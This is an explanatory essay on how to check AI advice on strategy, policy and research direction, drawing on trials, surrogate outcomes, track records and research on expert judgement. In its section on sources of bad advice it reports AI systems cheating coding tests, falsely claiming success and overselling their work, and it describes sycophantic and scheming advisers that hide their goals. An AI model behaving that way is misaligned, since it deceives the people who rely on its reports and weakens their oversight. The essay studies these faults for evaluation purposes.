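# Verifying AI advice on strategy, policy and research direction

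## Why this kind of advice is hard to check

Verifying AI advice means finding out whether an AI system's recommendation is good, if possible before anybody acts on it. Some AI output can be checked without trusting the system that produced it. A mathematician can go through a proof line by line or feed it to a proof-checking program, and a programmer can run code against a set of tests and see within seconds whether it fails. Advice on strategy, public policy or research direction is harder to check because it recommends an action in the world, the results may take years to appear, and many other things affect them. People can only use partial checks on such advice, which are tests that give some evidence about its quality without settling whether it is right.

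In each of these three examples, someone asks an AI system, the adviser, what to do. A foundation has money for one of two research programmes in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. One programme studies the internal computations of AI models in the hope of detecting deception, and the other develops ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The foundation asks which to fund. A government sees a rival massing troops on an ally's border and asks whether to try to deter an attack by threatening retaliation. A labour ministry wants to subsidise job training for the unemployed and asks who should qualify, whether to pay employers or trainees, and whether part of the money should depend on the trainee finding work.

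The AI adviser can write a fluent memo on any of these within minutes. The people who asked for it can check the arithmetic, look up the references and search for contradictions, but even if they find nothing wrong, they may still not know whether to make the threat.

### Waiting for the outcome

Outcome feedback, which means following advice and seeing what happens, is a poor way to test advice on strategy, policy and research direction.

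The outcome often comes too late to help. The ministry cares about what trainees earn several years on, by which time it has probably renewed the subsidy or scrapped it. Research can take longer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. They gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Someone who asked leading physicists about the aether in 1880 would have received a confident answer and waited 25 years to learn that it was wrong. Shorter delays are less of a problem. A strategy paper that nobody can judge when it is written may be fairly easy to judge six months later, if it made predictions that have since come true or failed.

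Results also have more than one cause. If the trainees' earnings rise, the training may be responsible, or a growing economy, or the fact that energetic people signed up. A judgement can even cause the result that seems to confirm it. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who had a reputation for spotting typhoid before anyone else. He felt each patient's tongue before making his forecast, and he was always right, because his hands carried the infection from bed to bed. Something similar but milder could happen in research funding. A large grant draws able people to whichever programme the adviser recommended, and the good papers they publish look like evidence that the adviser chose well.

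Sometimes the feedback never comes, because taking one action can prevent people from learning what the alternatives would have brought, as *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) points out. The foundation will not see the papers that the rejected programme would have written with its money. What would have happened under another choice is called the counterfactual. Hogarth and his co-authors describe a personnel manager who hires only candidates with a test score above 10. The manager cannot find out how the rejected candidates would have performed, so the test may look better or worse than it is. If the new recruits also get excellent mentors, their good work makes the test look even better.

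Advice on deterrence is also hard to check because deterrence succeeds when no attack happens. If the government makes the threat and the rival does not attack, the threat may have prevented a war, or the rival may never have meant to start one. An observer would see the same thing either way. If the rival does attack, that does not prove the advice bad, since a sensible gamble can lose, and this evidence comes only once a war has started. Bowkis and colleagues make a parallel point about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They warn that an overoptimistic safety assessment can lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone catches the mistake.

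### Judgement that never meets its results

If we cannot test the advice by its outcomes, the natural fallback is to ask someone with long experience whether it looks right. How much that helps depends on the feedback they received as they gained that experience. Hogarth calls a learning environment kind when people receive accurate and timely feedback on their judgements, and wicked when the feedback is missing or misleading. People in a wicked environment may fail to improve and, like the physician, can even grow confident in judgements that are quite inaccurate.

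The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting flawed intuitions, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied the successes of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert, but they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. People who forecast political events over the long term meet neither. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's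 study of political experts, whose long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

The three decisions fall short of this standard to different degrees. Job training comes closest, because there are many trainees and their earnings are recorded. A research funder sees far fewer cases, and sees them slowly. The deterrent threat is harder to place. Kahneman and Klein count warfare, along with poker, among the environments that are highly uncertain but still regular enough to reward skill. Yet grave crises between states are too rare to practise on, and the longer-run effects of a threat fall under political forecasting, where they think outcomes are close to unpredictable. An officer with excellent judgement about battles may be unable to judge whether a threat made today will keep the peace for ten years. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise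 and consider it normal among professionals. Kahneman's own examples are financiers, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but only "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on their long-term failures.

Asking experts how sure they are is not a reliable way to check their advice. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. He and Klein explain that confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is, and even flimsy information can be very consistent. A coherent memo from an AI adviser could likewise make its reader confident even when the evidence behind it is weak.

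There is some reason to think an AI adviser might succeed where human intuition fails. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human predictions with those of mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the humans were more accurate in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Rules do better where cues are weak, because they pick up faint regularities and apply them consistently. But building a rule requires a measurable criterion of success, a body of similar cases, and conditions unlikely to change much. The ministry can come close to supplying these, but the government facing a crisis cannot. In any case, a general-purpose AI model is not a rule that someone has fitted to past crises and tested on new ones.

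### The parts of a recommendation

Some parts of a recommendation are easier to test than the whole, so it helps to separate them. Suppose the adviser tells the ministry to pay the subsidy to employers. That advice will rest partly on forecasts, perhaps that unemployment will stay below 6 per cent next year and that 40,000 people will enrol. It will also rest on claims about the effects of each option, such as that trainees will earn more if the money goes to employers than if it goes to the trainees themselves. It assumes a list of options, which might have left out a wage subsidy with no training attached. Ranking the options also requires value judgments, such as whether a steady job for someone long out of work counts for more than a small pay rise for many people.

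Anyone can score the forecasts once the date arrives, if the adviser stated them precisely enough. Claims about cause and effect can be checked only partly, because the ministry will see what trainees earn under the design it picks but never what the same people would have earned under the other. It could run both designs on comparable groups and estimate the average difference, but the government can't test its threat that way. A reviewer can show that the list of options was too short by naming a better option, but nobody can show that the list was complete. No result will prove the values right or wrong, so the ministry can check only whether the adviser ranked the options by the ministry's values or brought in others without saying so.

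Scoring an adviser's forecasts may not reveal what is wrong with the advice. An adviser might correctly predict that a rival will back down if threatened, but still give bad advice by leaving out the option of privately offering talks, which would have achieved the same result with less risk.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, so people can verify the result and experts reliably agree on it. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good.

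A task can be fuzzy and still be easy to check. Few people could specify exactly what makes a photograph a photograph of a bus, yet nearly everyone can tell whether an AI system has labelled one correctly. Bowkis and colleagues limit their concern to hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Asking more reviewers and averaging their answers would help the foundation if their errors were random, but not if they erred in the same direction, as the believers in the aether did.

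One of the paper's examples of such tasks is steering a body of research, which means deciding which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. This is almost exactly the foundation's question. The paper is about alignment research, and its argument rests on the history of science and known faults of current AI systems rather than on an experiment on research funding. Still, the definition seems to fit the deterrence question too, since experts have done poorly at long-range political judgement. The training subsidy is a mixed case, because earnings can be measured but people can disagree about what the subsidy should achieve.

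Crisp work can also involve fuzzy choices that are easy to miss. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI system searches for harmful behaviour in another. The work looks like running tests, but someone has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret the results. Similarly, the adviser's code for estimating the effect of training could run without errors but use a badly chosen comparison group.

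### Sources of bad advice

The simplest reason for bad advice is that the adviser lacks the necessary knowledge or reasoning ability, or that the question is too hard for anyone. Advice can also be bad because of what training rewarded, and weak human judgement makes this problem worse.

In a 2021 guest post on the blog *Cold Takes*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compares people who train an AI system by rewarding behaviour that looks good to them to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company. The child has to hire an adult to run it, with no references and no trusted grown-up to help. Some candidates are saints, who want to serve the child's long-term interests. Some are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run. Others are schemers, who want control of the company for their own purposes. The child can ask the candidates to explain their strategies,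 but doesn't know which strategies are good. A work trial would help little, because sycophants and schemers would both make sure it went well. Beyond Cotra's concern about motives, a saint could also be incompetent.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train a system on human ratings, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones human raters do not notice. The paper cites developers' own figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. An independent test can still expose such mistakes when a task has clear criteria for success, but there is no such test for a memorandum on deterrence.

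Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), reports something like this from his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. They oversold what they had done and played down problems, mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard to check. His impression is that the apparent quality of AI output is improving faster than its actual quality. This is one heavy user's experience, and he says he pushes the models harder than most people do. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that the behaviour will be much reduced within a year on tasks like his, but that it will very likely persist where checking is hardest and experts often disagree.

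Greenblatt does not think these faults are deliberate sabotage. Scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, would be deliberate sabotage or worse. A scheming AI may give excellent advice for years so that people will trust it with the decision that matters to its hidden objective.

These faults can be difficult to tell apart from outside. Greenblatt often could not say whether a model had failed to do something properly or had, in some sense, not tried. But ruling out each one takes different evidence. A record of good results on similar problems is strong evidence against incompetence. It is weaker evidence against approval-seeking if the adviser had learned to please the people who graded those results, and it does little to rule out scheming.

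The foundation, the government and the ministry still have to decide. They can look at the adviser's past record, score its forecasts, ask critics to challenge its arguments and consult experts, and each of these checks will catch some faults and miss others. That leaves open how much to rely on each check, whether skill at checkable work is evidence of skill at the rest, and whether several weak checks together make a strong one. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that they do when the checks share errors.

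## Trials and early indicators: policy and business advice

Suppose the labour ministry follows its adviser and pays the training subsidy to employers, and a year later 58 per cent of the trainees have jobs. The ministry doesn't know how many would have had jobs if it had paid the trainees directly. If the answer is 50 per cent, the advice was good, but if it is 65 per cent, some people are out of work because of the advice. The minister can't tell which is true from the 58 per cent alone, though people readily judge a decision by how it turned out.

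The counterfactual is also missing for each individual trainee. Following a trainee for longer or collecting more detail will not show what they would have earned under the other design.

### Comparing groups by lot

The ministry can't recover the missing figure for one person, but it can estimate the average difference across many. It could assign each of 2,000 eligible people at random to one of the two designs. Assignment wouldn't depend on age, motivation or anything else, so the two groups would be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Each group then shows roughly what would have happened to the other. If 58 per cent of the employer-paid group have jobs after a year and 52 per cent of the trainee-paid group do, the estimated effect is 6 percentage points.

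Chance can still make the groups differ, so their size matters. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points either way, and the ministry can be fairly confident that paying employers worked better. With 100 in each, the margin is about 14 points, and paying employers might easily have done harm. A trial can also mislead if the groups affect each other. If trainees in the employer-payment group take vacancies that people in the other group would have filled, the comparison exaggerates the benefit.

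The ministry could run this trial without trusting its adviser, because the result doesn't depend on where the recommendation came from. But the trial would test only that recommendation. Researchers who want to know whether AI advice is useful more generally have instead randomised who gets to use an AI adviser.

### An AI mentor for Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a trial of this sort with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, from fast-food outlets to poultry farms. They gave 322 randomly chosen owners free use, through WhatsApp, of an AI mentor that ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The other 318 received business guides for small firms in developing countries. Earlier research had found that such guides almost never have an effect, so they served as a placebo. Without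 a placebo, the mentor might have appeared to work only because an offer of help prompts people to think harder about their business or to report rosier figures.

Owners could ask the mentor about anything, and it usually answered with three to five suggestions. One coffee seller asked how to politely refuse credit to customers who never paid. Because owners could choose their own questions, the trial is more relevant to advice on strategy than most earlier experiments with generative AI, which set narrow tasks such as writing advertising copy.

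The researchers measured business results but had to rely on what the owners reported. They surveyed the owners three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began, and combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index. They did not detect an average effect. One of their main estimates was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the businesses differ from one another. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 0.16, so the effect could be a small loss or a modest gain.

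The average concealed a difference between weaker and stronger businesses. The researchers had announced in advance that they would compare owners whose businesses were below the median before the trial with those above it. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the mentor made the weaker businesses do nearly 10 per cent worse, while the stronger ones may have gained over 15 per cent. The evidence for the loss is better. After correcting for the number of tests they ran, Otis and colleagues give p-values of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. A p-value is, roughly, how often chance alone would produce a result that large.

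The researchers found no clear difference between weaker and stronger owners in the quality of their questions or of the answers they received. Owners with the mentor received about 24 suggestions on average, and the two groups seem to have acted on different ones. Weaker owners more often turned to generic measures. Without the mentor, 39 per cent of them mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, and access to the mentor raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their particular business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the explanation has changed since an earlier version, which a summary on the Innovation Growth Lab website described as attributing the losses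 to weaker owners seeking help with harder tasks.

If the later explanation is right, the owners who lost money were the ones who could not tell good suggestions from bad, which is the problem of verification on a small scale. The trial would then have tested the mentor and its users together. To learn from the trial, a ministry would have to ask whether its own officials choose among suggestions more like the stronger owners or the weaker ones.

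### Plans for a start-up

A second experiment measured how good people's plans looked to experts. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes a December 2024 trial in which strategy researchers recruited 976 managers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each manager wrote a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve food waste in restaurants within five years. The managers also estimated the plan's chance of success and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7.

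Then they revised the plan. They were randomly assigned to work alone, with access to a chat with OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o, or with access to an agentic system that the researchers had built on the same model. In the agentic system, one AI component sent each request either to an assistant that proposed theories of how the business would create value or to another that explained and coached. Two experts graded the original and revised versions of every plan from 1 to 5, without knowing what help its author had received.

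The table gives the changes compared with managers who worked alone.

| Help and group | Quality as experts rated it (1 to 5) | Manager's own estimate of success | Manager's confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all managers | +0.26 | +1.7 points | +0.21 |
| Agentic system, all managers | no clear change | +3.3 points | +0.23 |
| Agentic system, ten or more years as a manager | +0.42 | +4.0 points | +0.39 |
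| Agentic system, managers with PhDs | no clear change | +8.4 points | no clear change |

Managers with GPT-4o wrote somewhat better plans and were more confident in them. Managers with the agentic system were also more confident, but on average their plans were no better. The gap between confidence and quality was widest among those with PhDs, whose estimates of success rose by 8.4 percentage points with no clear gain in quality. The paper's abstract describes the experienced managers as improving "without confidence inflation", but in the detailed results their confidence rose by more than the average. Perhaps the researchers mean that the extra confidence was justified because the plans had also improved.

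The subgroup results are tentative. Only 184 managers had the longer experience and only 113 had PhDs, and the researchers divided each group among the three conditions. The increases of 1.7 and 4.0 points also narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the result for the whole sample shows that managers can feel more confident after using an AI system without having produced a better plan.

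Nobody launched any of these businesses. The experiment used one task, two expert raters and one underlying model, and the researchers acknowledge that newer models might produce different patterns. The Kenyan trial has a similar limit, because companies replace AI models faster than researchers can track the results of the models' advice.

### Early measures in place of late ones

Even with a perfect randomised trial, the ministry would have to wait years to measure the earnings it cares about. In the meantime, it could use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a later result. Cancer researchers, for example, measure tumour size because waiting to see who survives would take too long.

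The crudest approach is to assume that an early effect will last. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) tests this assumption with data from GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. Researchers followed the participants for nine years after random assignment. The average effect on employment over the first eight years was a poor estimate of the effect in the ninth, falling outside the confidence interval for that year.

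Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures according to how well they predict the late result. The ministry would first run its trial and record, say, employment and earnings over the first six quarters. It would then look for older records of similar people that include both these early measures and earnings years later. The older records need not show who received any training. From them the ministry would estimate the surrogate index, which is the late result to expect for a person with given early results and background:

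μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Y is later earnings, S is the set of early measures and X is what the ministry knew about the person beforehand. Finally, the ministry would calculate the index for everyone in the trial and estimate the long-term effect as the difference between the two groups' averages.

This works under three assumptions. First, assignment in the trial must be random, or as good as random once the ministry allows for people's backgrounds. Second, the link between early and late results must be the same in the older records as in the trial, which could fail if the records come from a boom and the trial from a recession. Third, the policy must affect the late result only through the early measures. This last assumption, called surrogacy, is the hardest to defend.

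Athey and colleagues also tested the method on GAIN. They hid the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to link early results to later ones. With six quarters of data from Riverside, their estimates came close to the long-run effects observed there. Their estimate of the effect on average employment also had a standard error 35 per cent smaller than that of the estimate made after waiting nine years. This is a strong result for job training, but the sites all belonged to one programme in one state. Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results across several studies.

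### How an early indicator can point the wrong way

Suppose the ministry uses only one early measure, the number of months each trainee works in the first year. Its trial shows that trainees work two more months when the subsidy goes to employers. In the older records, each extra month of work in the first year goes with 300 euros more in annual earnings five years later. The ministry multiplies the two figures and expects a gain of 600 euros a year.

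Now suppose that employers who receive the subsidy put people straight to work and neglect the training. The share of trainees who finish a recognised qualification is 25 percentage points lower than when the trainees get the money. Among people with the same early work record, the qualification adds 4,000 euros a year to later earnings, so the average loss is a quarter of that, or 1,000 euros. The true effect is

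(2 × 300) − (0.25 × 4,000) = −400 euros a year.

The policy makes people poorer, although the early indicator suggested a gain. The trial was sound and the ministry had correctly estimated the value of a month's work, but it had overlooked a second way the policy affects later earnings.

If the ministry had also recorded qualifications and included them in the index, it would have reached the right answer. This is the main argument for using several early measures. But the ministry might still miss a third path, such as later employers thinking less of someone whose first job was subsidised. It cannot tell from the data whether it has measured every path, because the trial lacks the late results and the older records do not cover people under the policy. Athey and colleagues state that surrogacy cannot be tested in this situation, although researchers can test it when they have the late results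 from an earlier programme.

The 300 euros could be wrong too. Motivated people tend to find work early and earn more later, so part of the 300 euros may reflect their motivation. Placing a less motivated person in a job for an extra month would then add less than 300 euros. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) correct for such hidden traits with indirect measures of them, such as test scores from before the training. In data from Job Corps, an American training programme, their estimates came close to the experimental results where the standard index was biased. But they also have to assume that the policy affects later outcomes only through the early measures.

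The experts' grades in the food-waste experiment are also a surrogate outcome, standing in for whether the business would succeed. Even if higher-graded plans succeed more often when people write them alone, an AI system might raise a plan's grade by making it clearer and more persuasive without improving the business idea. Higher grades would then not predict success for plans written with AI help. This possibility matters more for AI advice than for most human advice, given the concern of Bowkis and colleagues that training on human ratings leaves behind the mistakes raters don't notice.

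### Predicting the results of experiments

Another way to test an adviser is to have it predict the results of experiments it cannot have read about. If its predictions are accurate across many experiments, its claims about cause and effect deserve more weight on similar questions.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to the materials in 70 US survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the model's training data. GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters.

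This is good evidence that a language model can predict which messages will change people's answers more than others, but weaker evidence about policy. A ministry that weighs benefits against costs needs to know the size of an effect, and a high correlation does not show that the predicted sizes are right, since doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. Survey experiments also usually record people's answers soon after they read something, whereas the ministry wants to know what people will earn after years of dealing with employers.

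The Kenyan trial shows how a prediction could go wrong when the setting changes. In the earlier experiments that Otis and colleagues review, AI assistance had helped the weakest performers most. An adviser that extrapolated from those experiments would have predicted the opposite of what happened in Kenya. If an adviser predicts survey experiments well, that is therefore a reason to trust its predictions about other survey experiments, but less reason to trust its predictions about an open-ended programme.

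### Where there is no comparison group

The government facing troops on its ally's border has no comparison group for its threat, and no large set of records from similar crises to show which early signs predict a lasting peace. In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) quotes the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 that some situations are "far too unique" for statistics to offer any guidance.

The foundation is only slightly better off. It could award small grants at random among several hundred applicants to learn whether the money helps individual researchers, but this would not show which of its two research programmes will do more for AI safety. There are only two programmes to compare, and they influence each other because researchers move between fields and read each other's papers. Even the ministry has this problem if it asks about the whole economy. A trial can compare two ways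 of paying for training, but a national subsidy might change wages and hiring everywhere, which would leave no unaffected group for comparison.

In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), the contributors disagree about how much of business strategy lies beyond this limit. Felipe Csaszar accepts that strategy has largely been "a nonverifiable domain" but thinks researchers can change that with standard prediction tasks, such as forecasting how a product launch will turn out. Teppo Felin replies that strategy is specific to the company and depends on reasoning about a future unlike the past, which would make other companies' results a poor guide. Csaszar's proposal seems promising for product launches, which are numerous and produce results fairly soon, but less so for grave crises between states. Csaszar himself would keep human oversight where the stakes are high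 and the feedback is weak.

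## Track records: how much past decisions can show

The government cannot run a trial of its threat, but it can check how the adviser's earlier recommendations turned out. A track record of decisions lists what the adviser recommended, what the other options were and what happened next. It is harder to score than a record of forecasts, which contains only probabilities and events. If the adviser said there was a 70 per cent chance that a rival would withdraw its troops, anyone can later see whether the troops left. But to count "make the threat" as a success, the government has to believe that the options it did not try would have gone worse.

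A record of decisions is still the more relevant of the two, because it reflects everything that goes into advice, including which options the adviser thought of and how much it valued each result. But such a record is easy to misread and usually has too few cases to show much.

### Good decisions with bad results

People tend to judge a past decision by its result, even when the result adds no information about how good the decision was. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated it in five experiments with students. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the physician's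 decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man recovered and −0.05 when he died. Of eight students asked afterwards whether the outcome should count, seven said no, though all seven had shown the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment online with 692 people and found the effect again.

The bias persists even when people learn how the rejected option would have turned out. In another experiment, a man takes a sure 200 dollars over an 80 per cent chance of 300, and then learns how the gamble would have ended. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, although he knew the same odds in both cases.

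The last experiment comes closest to the question of whether to trust an adviser. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for them both, and that each of them would win 20 dollars whenever the card drawn was red. In one version, the classmate draws first from a mystery deck, whose mix of colours is unknown, and then switches to an ordinary deck, which is half red. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck is short of red ones, than after a red card, so a classmate who loses the first draw has made the better second choice. But when the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let them decide again and 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

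Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is fair evidence if the decision maker knew things that the judge does not, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead people about them. Outcomes also help people learn the odds across a series of similar decisions. Both points apply to an AI adviser. The ministry can read the adviser's memo but can't be sure that it gives the real grounds for the recommendation, so results provide evidence that the ministry can't get from reading the memo.

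When a decision turns out badly, Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing it from the decision maker's viewpoint at the time. The ministry would do well to reread the memos behind its successes too. Baron and Hershey note that governments don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well, although a lucky success may rest on the same faulty reasoning as a failure.

### How many decisions it takes

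Suppose the ministry wants to know whether its adviser is right 60 per cent of the time or only 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss. "Right" means that the recommended option does better than the main alternative, and we assume for now that the ministry can tell whether it did. An adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time would be valuable over many decisions.

Each right decision is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely from the skilled adviser as from the coin-tosser. Each wrong one is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as likely. If the adviser gets seven out of ten right, the ministry should multiply its odds that the adviser is skilled by

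1.2⁷ × 0.8³ ≈ 1.8.

Someone who began with even odds that the adviser is skilled should raise that chance only to about 65 per cent after seeing a record of seven out of ten, although the record sounds more convincing than that.

Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 that an adviser is skilled rather than a coin-tosser takes about 150 decisions on average. A skilled adviser will typically get 90 of them right and 60 wrong, and 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ is about 20. If the ministry began by thinking that only one adviser in ten is skilled, it would need roughly 260 decisions. Starting from even odds, it would need only about 16 to distinguish an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time from a coin-tosser with the same confidence. A short record can therefore identify a terrible or extraordinary adviser, but most of the advisers a ministry has to choose between will probably be closer in skill.

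The calculation so far assumes that the ministry always knows which option was better. Suppose it gets this wrong one time in five, whoever gave the advice. A skilled adviser will then appear right only 56 per cent of the time, and the coin-tosser will still appear right half the time. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 415 decisions instead of 150.

It also assumes that the outcomes are independent. If the adviser recommends training subsidies in 150 towns and the national economy booms, most of them will look like successes together. Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent cases would give an equally precise estimate of the adviser's success rate. For n decisions whose outcomes all correlate with one another at r, the number is

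n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation between decisions is 0.1, which is weak by most standards, 150 decisions provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones. More decisions of the same kind barely help, because at that correlation the equivalent number can never exceed ten. The government is in a worse position because it may face only a handful of grave crises in a generation.

### Lucky advisers and large wins

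People usually hear about an adviser because its record is good, which makes that record weaker evidence of skill than if they had picked the adviser at random. Suppose 100 advisers have each made ten decisions. Ten of them are right 60 per cent of the time and the other 90 are guessing. On average, between six and seven advisers will have got at least eight decisions right, and about five of those will be guessers. A ministry that hires one of these high scorers will therefore probably hire a guesser.

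Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a correct prediction of a rare, extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement. Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who overreact to a signal often predict such events, while someone who weighs all the evidence seldom does.

Suppose ten of 1,000 research projects will be great successes. A careful adviser predicts that four projects will succeed and is right about two, while a rash adviser predicts that 200 will and is right about six. Half of the careful adviser's picks succeed, compared with 3 per cent of the rash adviser's. But a foundation that knows only that one of the two advisers predicted a particular success should think it three times as likely to have been the rash one.

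Denrell and Fang tested their argument with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the interest rate and inflation forecasts that economists gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts (six) was the least accurate overall, missing the actual figures by 41.5 per cent on average, against 17.4 per cent for the others. The most accurate forecaster in the last period of the data had predicted high inflation after visiting a jeans maker who could not keep up with demand for 250-dollar jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

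One analyst's bad average is weak evidence by itself, and interest rates may not behave like research projects or wars. But the argument doesn't depend on that analyst, because it holds wherever extreme events are rare and some advisers predict them much more readily than others. This also means the government shouldn't judge an adviser only by the wars that broke out, since an adviser that predicted war every month would have a perfect record on those.

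Suppose the foundation is considering an adviser that once recommended ten research grants. Nine produced little, and the tenth led to a discovery worth more than all ten grants cost. The adviser would look superb if the foundation averaged the returns, but useless if it left out the best grant. Neither judgment is quite fair, because the purpose of research funding may be to produce a few large successes.

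A more useful question is how often a guesser would have produced the same record. Suppose one grant in 20 leads to a major discovery when grants are chosen blindly, and a skilled adviser doubles that rate to one in ten. A blind chooser would get exactly one discovery in ten grants about 32 per cent of the time, and a skilled adviser about 39 per cent. That record multiplies the odds that the adviser is skilled by about 1.2, however valuable the discovery was. Denrell goes further, saying that successful bold predictions do not signal competence at all. That seems too strong if the foundation can see all ten recommendations, but it is about right if the foundation can see only the one that led to the discovery.

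The foundation can also check whether advisers who did well in one period do well in the next, since mere luck should not last. According to Big Think, the *Wall Street Journal*'s annual ranking of economic forecasters has a different winner almost every year. But *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports on a tournament in which some forecasters were better than others and their skill was surprisingly consistent over time. In that tournament, 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 geopolitical events over two years. A tournament like this can separate skill from luck, which a list of ten strategic decisions can't, because the forecasters answer many precise questions that organisers can settle quickly.

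### How human experts have done

The largest studies of expert judgement about politics and security have also scored forecasts rather than decisions. In the best known, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions over almost 20 years from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, a typical question gave three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the experts rated how likely each outcome was.

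*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) compares the experts' predictions with random guessing and with a simple rule that predicted more of the same. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than the rule. Formal statistical models did best.

Tetlock divided the experts by how they thought. Those he called hedgehogs applied one big idea to many subjects and were far more likely to call something certain or impossible. Those he called foxes drew on many ideas and sources and were less sure of themselves. The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while the foxes beat it and sometimes beat the extrapolation rule, though not by much. The two groups did not differ in ideology, qualifications or access to classified information.

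The government can't rely on a fox's style in its AI adviser's memos as a sign of good forecasting. Tetlock's experts wrote "however" because they were weighing one consideration against another, but an AI system can write in that style when asked to, even if doing so doesn't improve its forecasts.

Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan that the questions made random guessing, the "chimpanzee" in the comparison, look too good. The questions were hard and offered only sensible answers, so nobody could lose points for an absurd prediction, such as economic growth of a million per cent. This is a good reason not to conclude that experts know no more than chimpanzees. It is a weaker excuse for experts losing to a rule that predicts more of the same, which Collins thinks is the better comparison.

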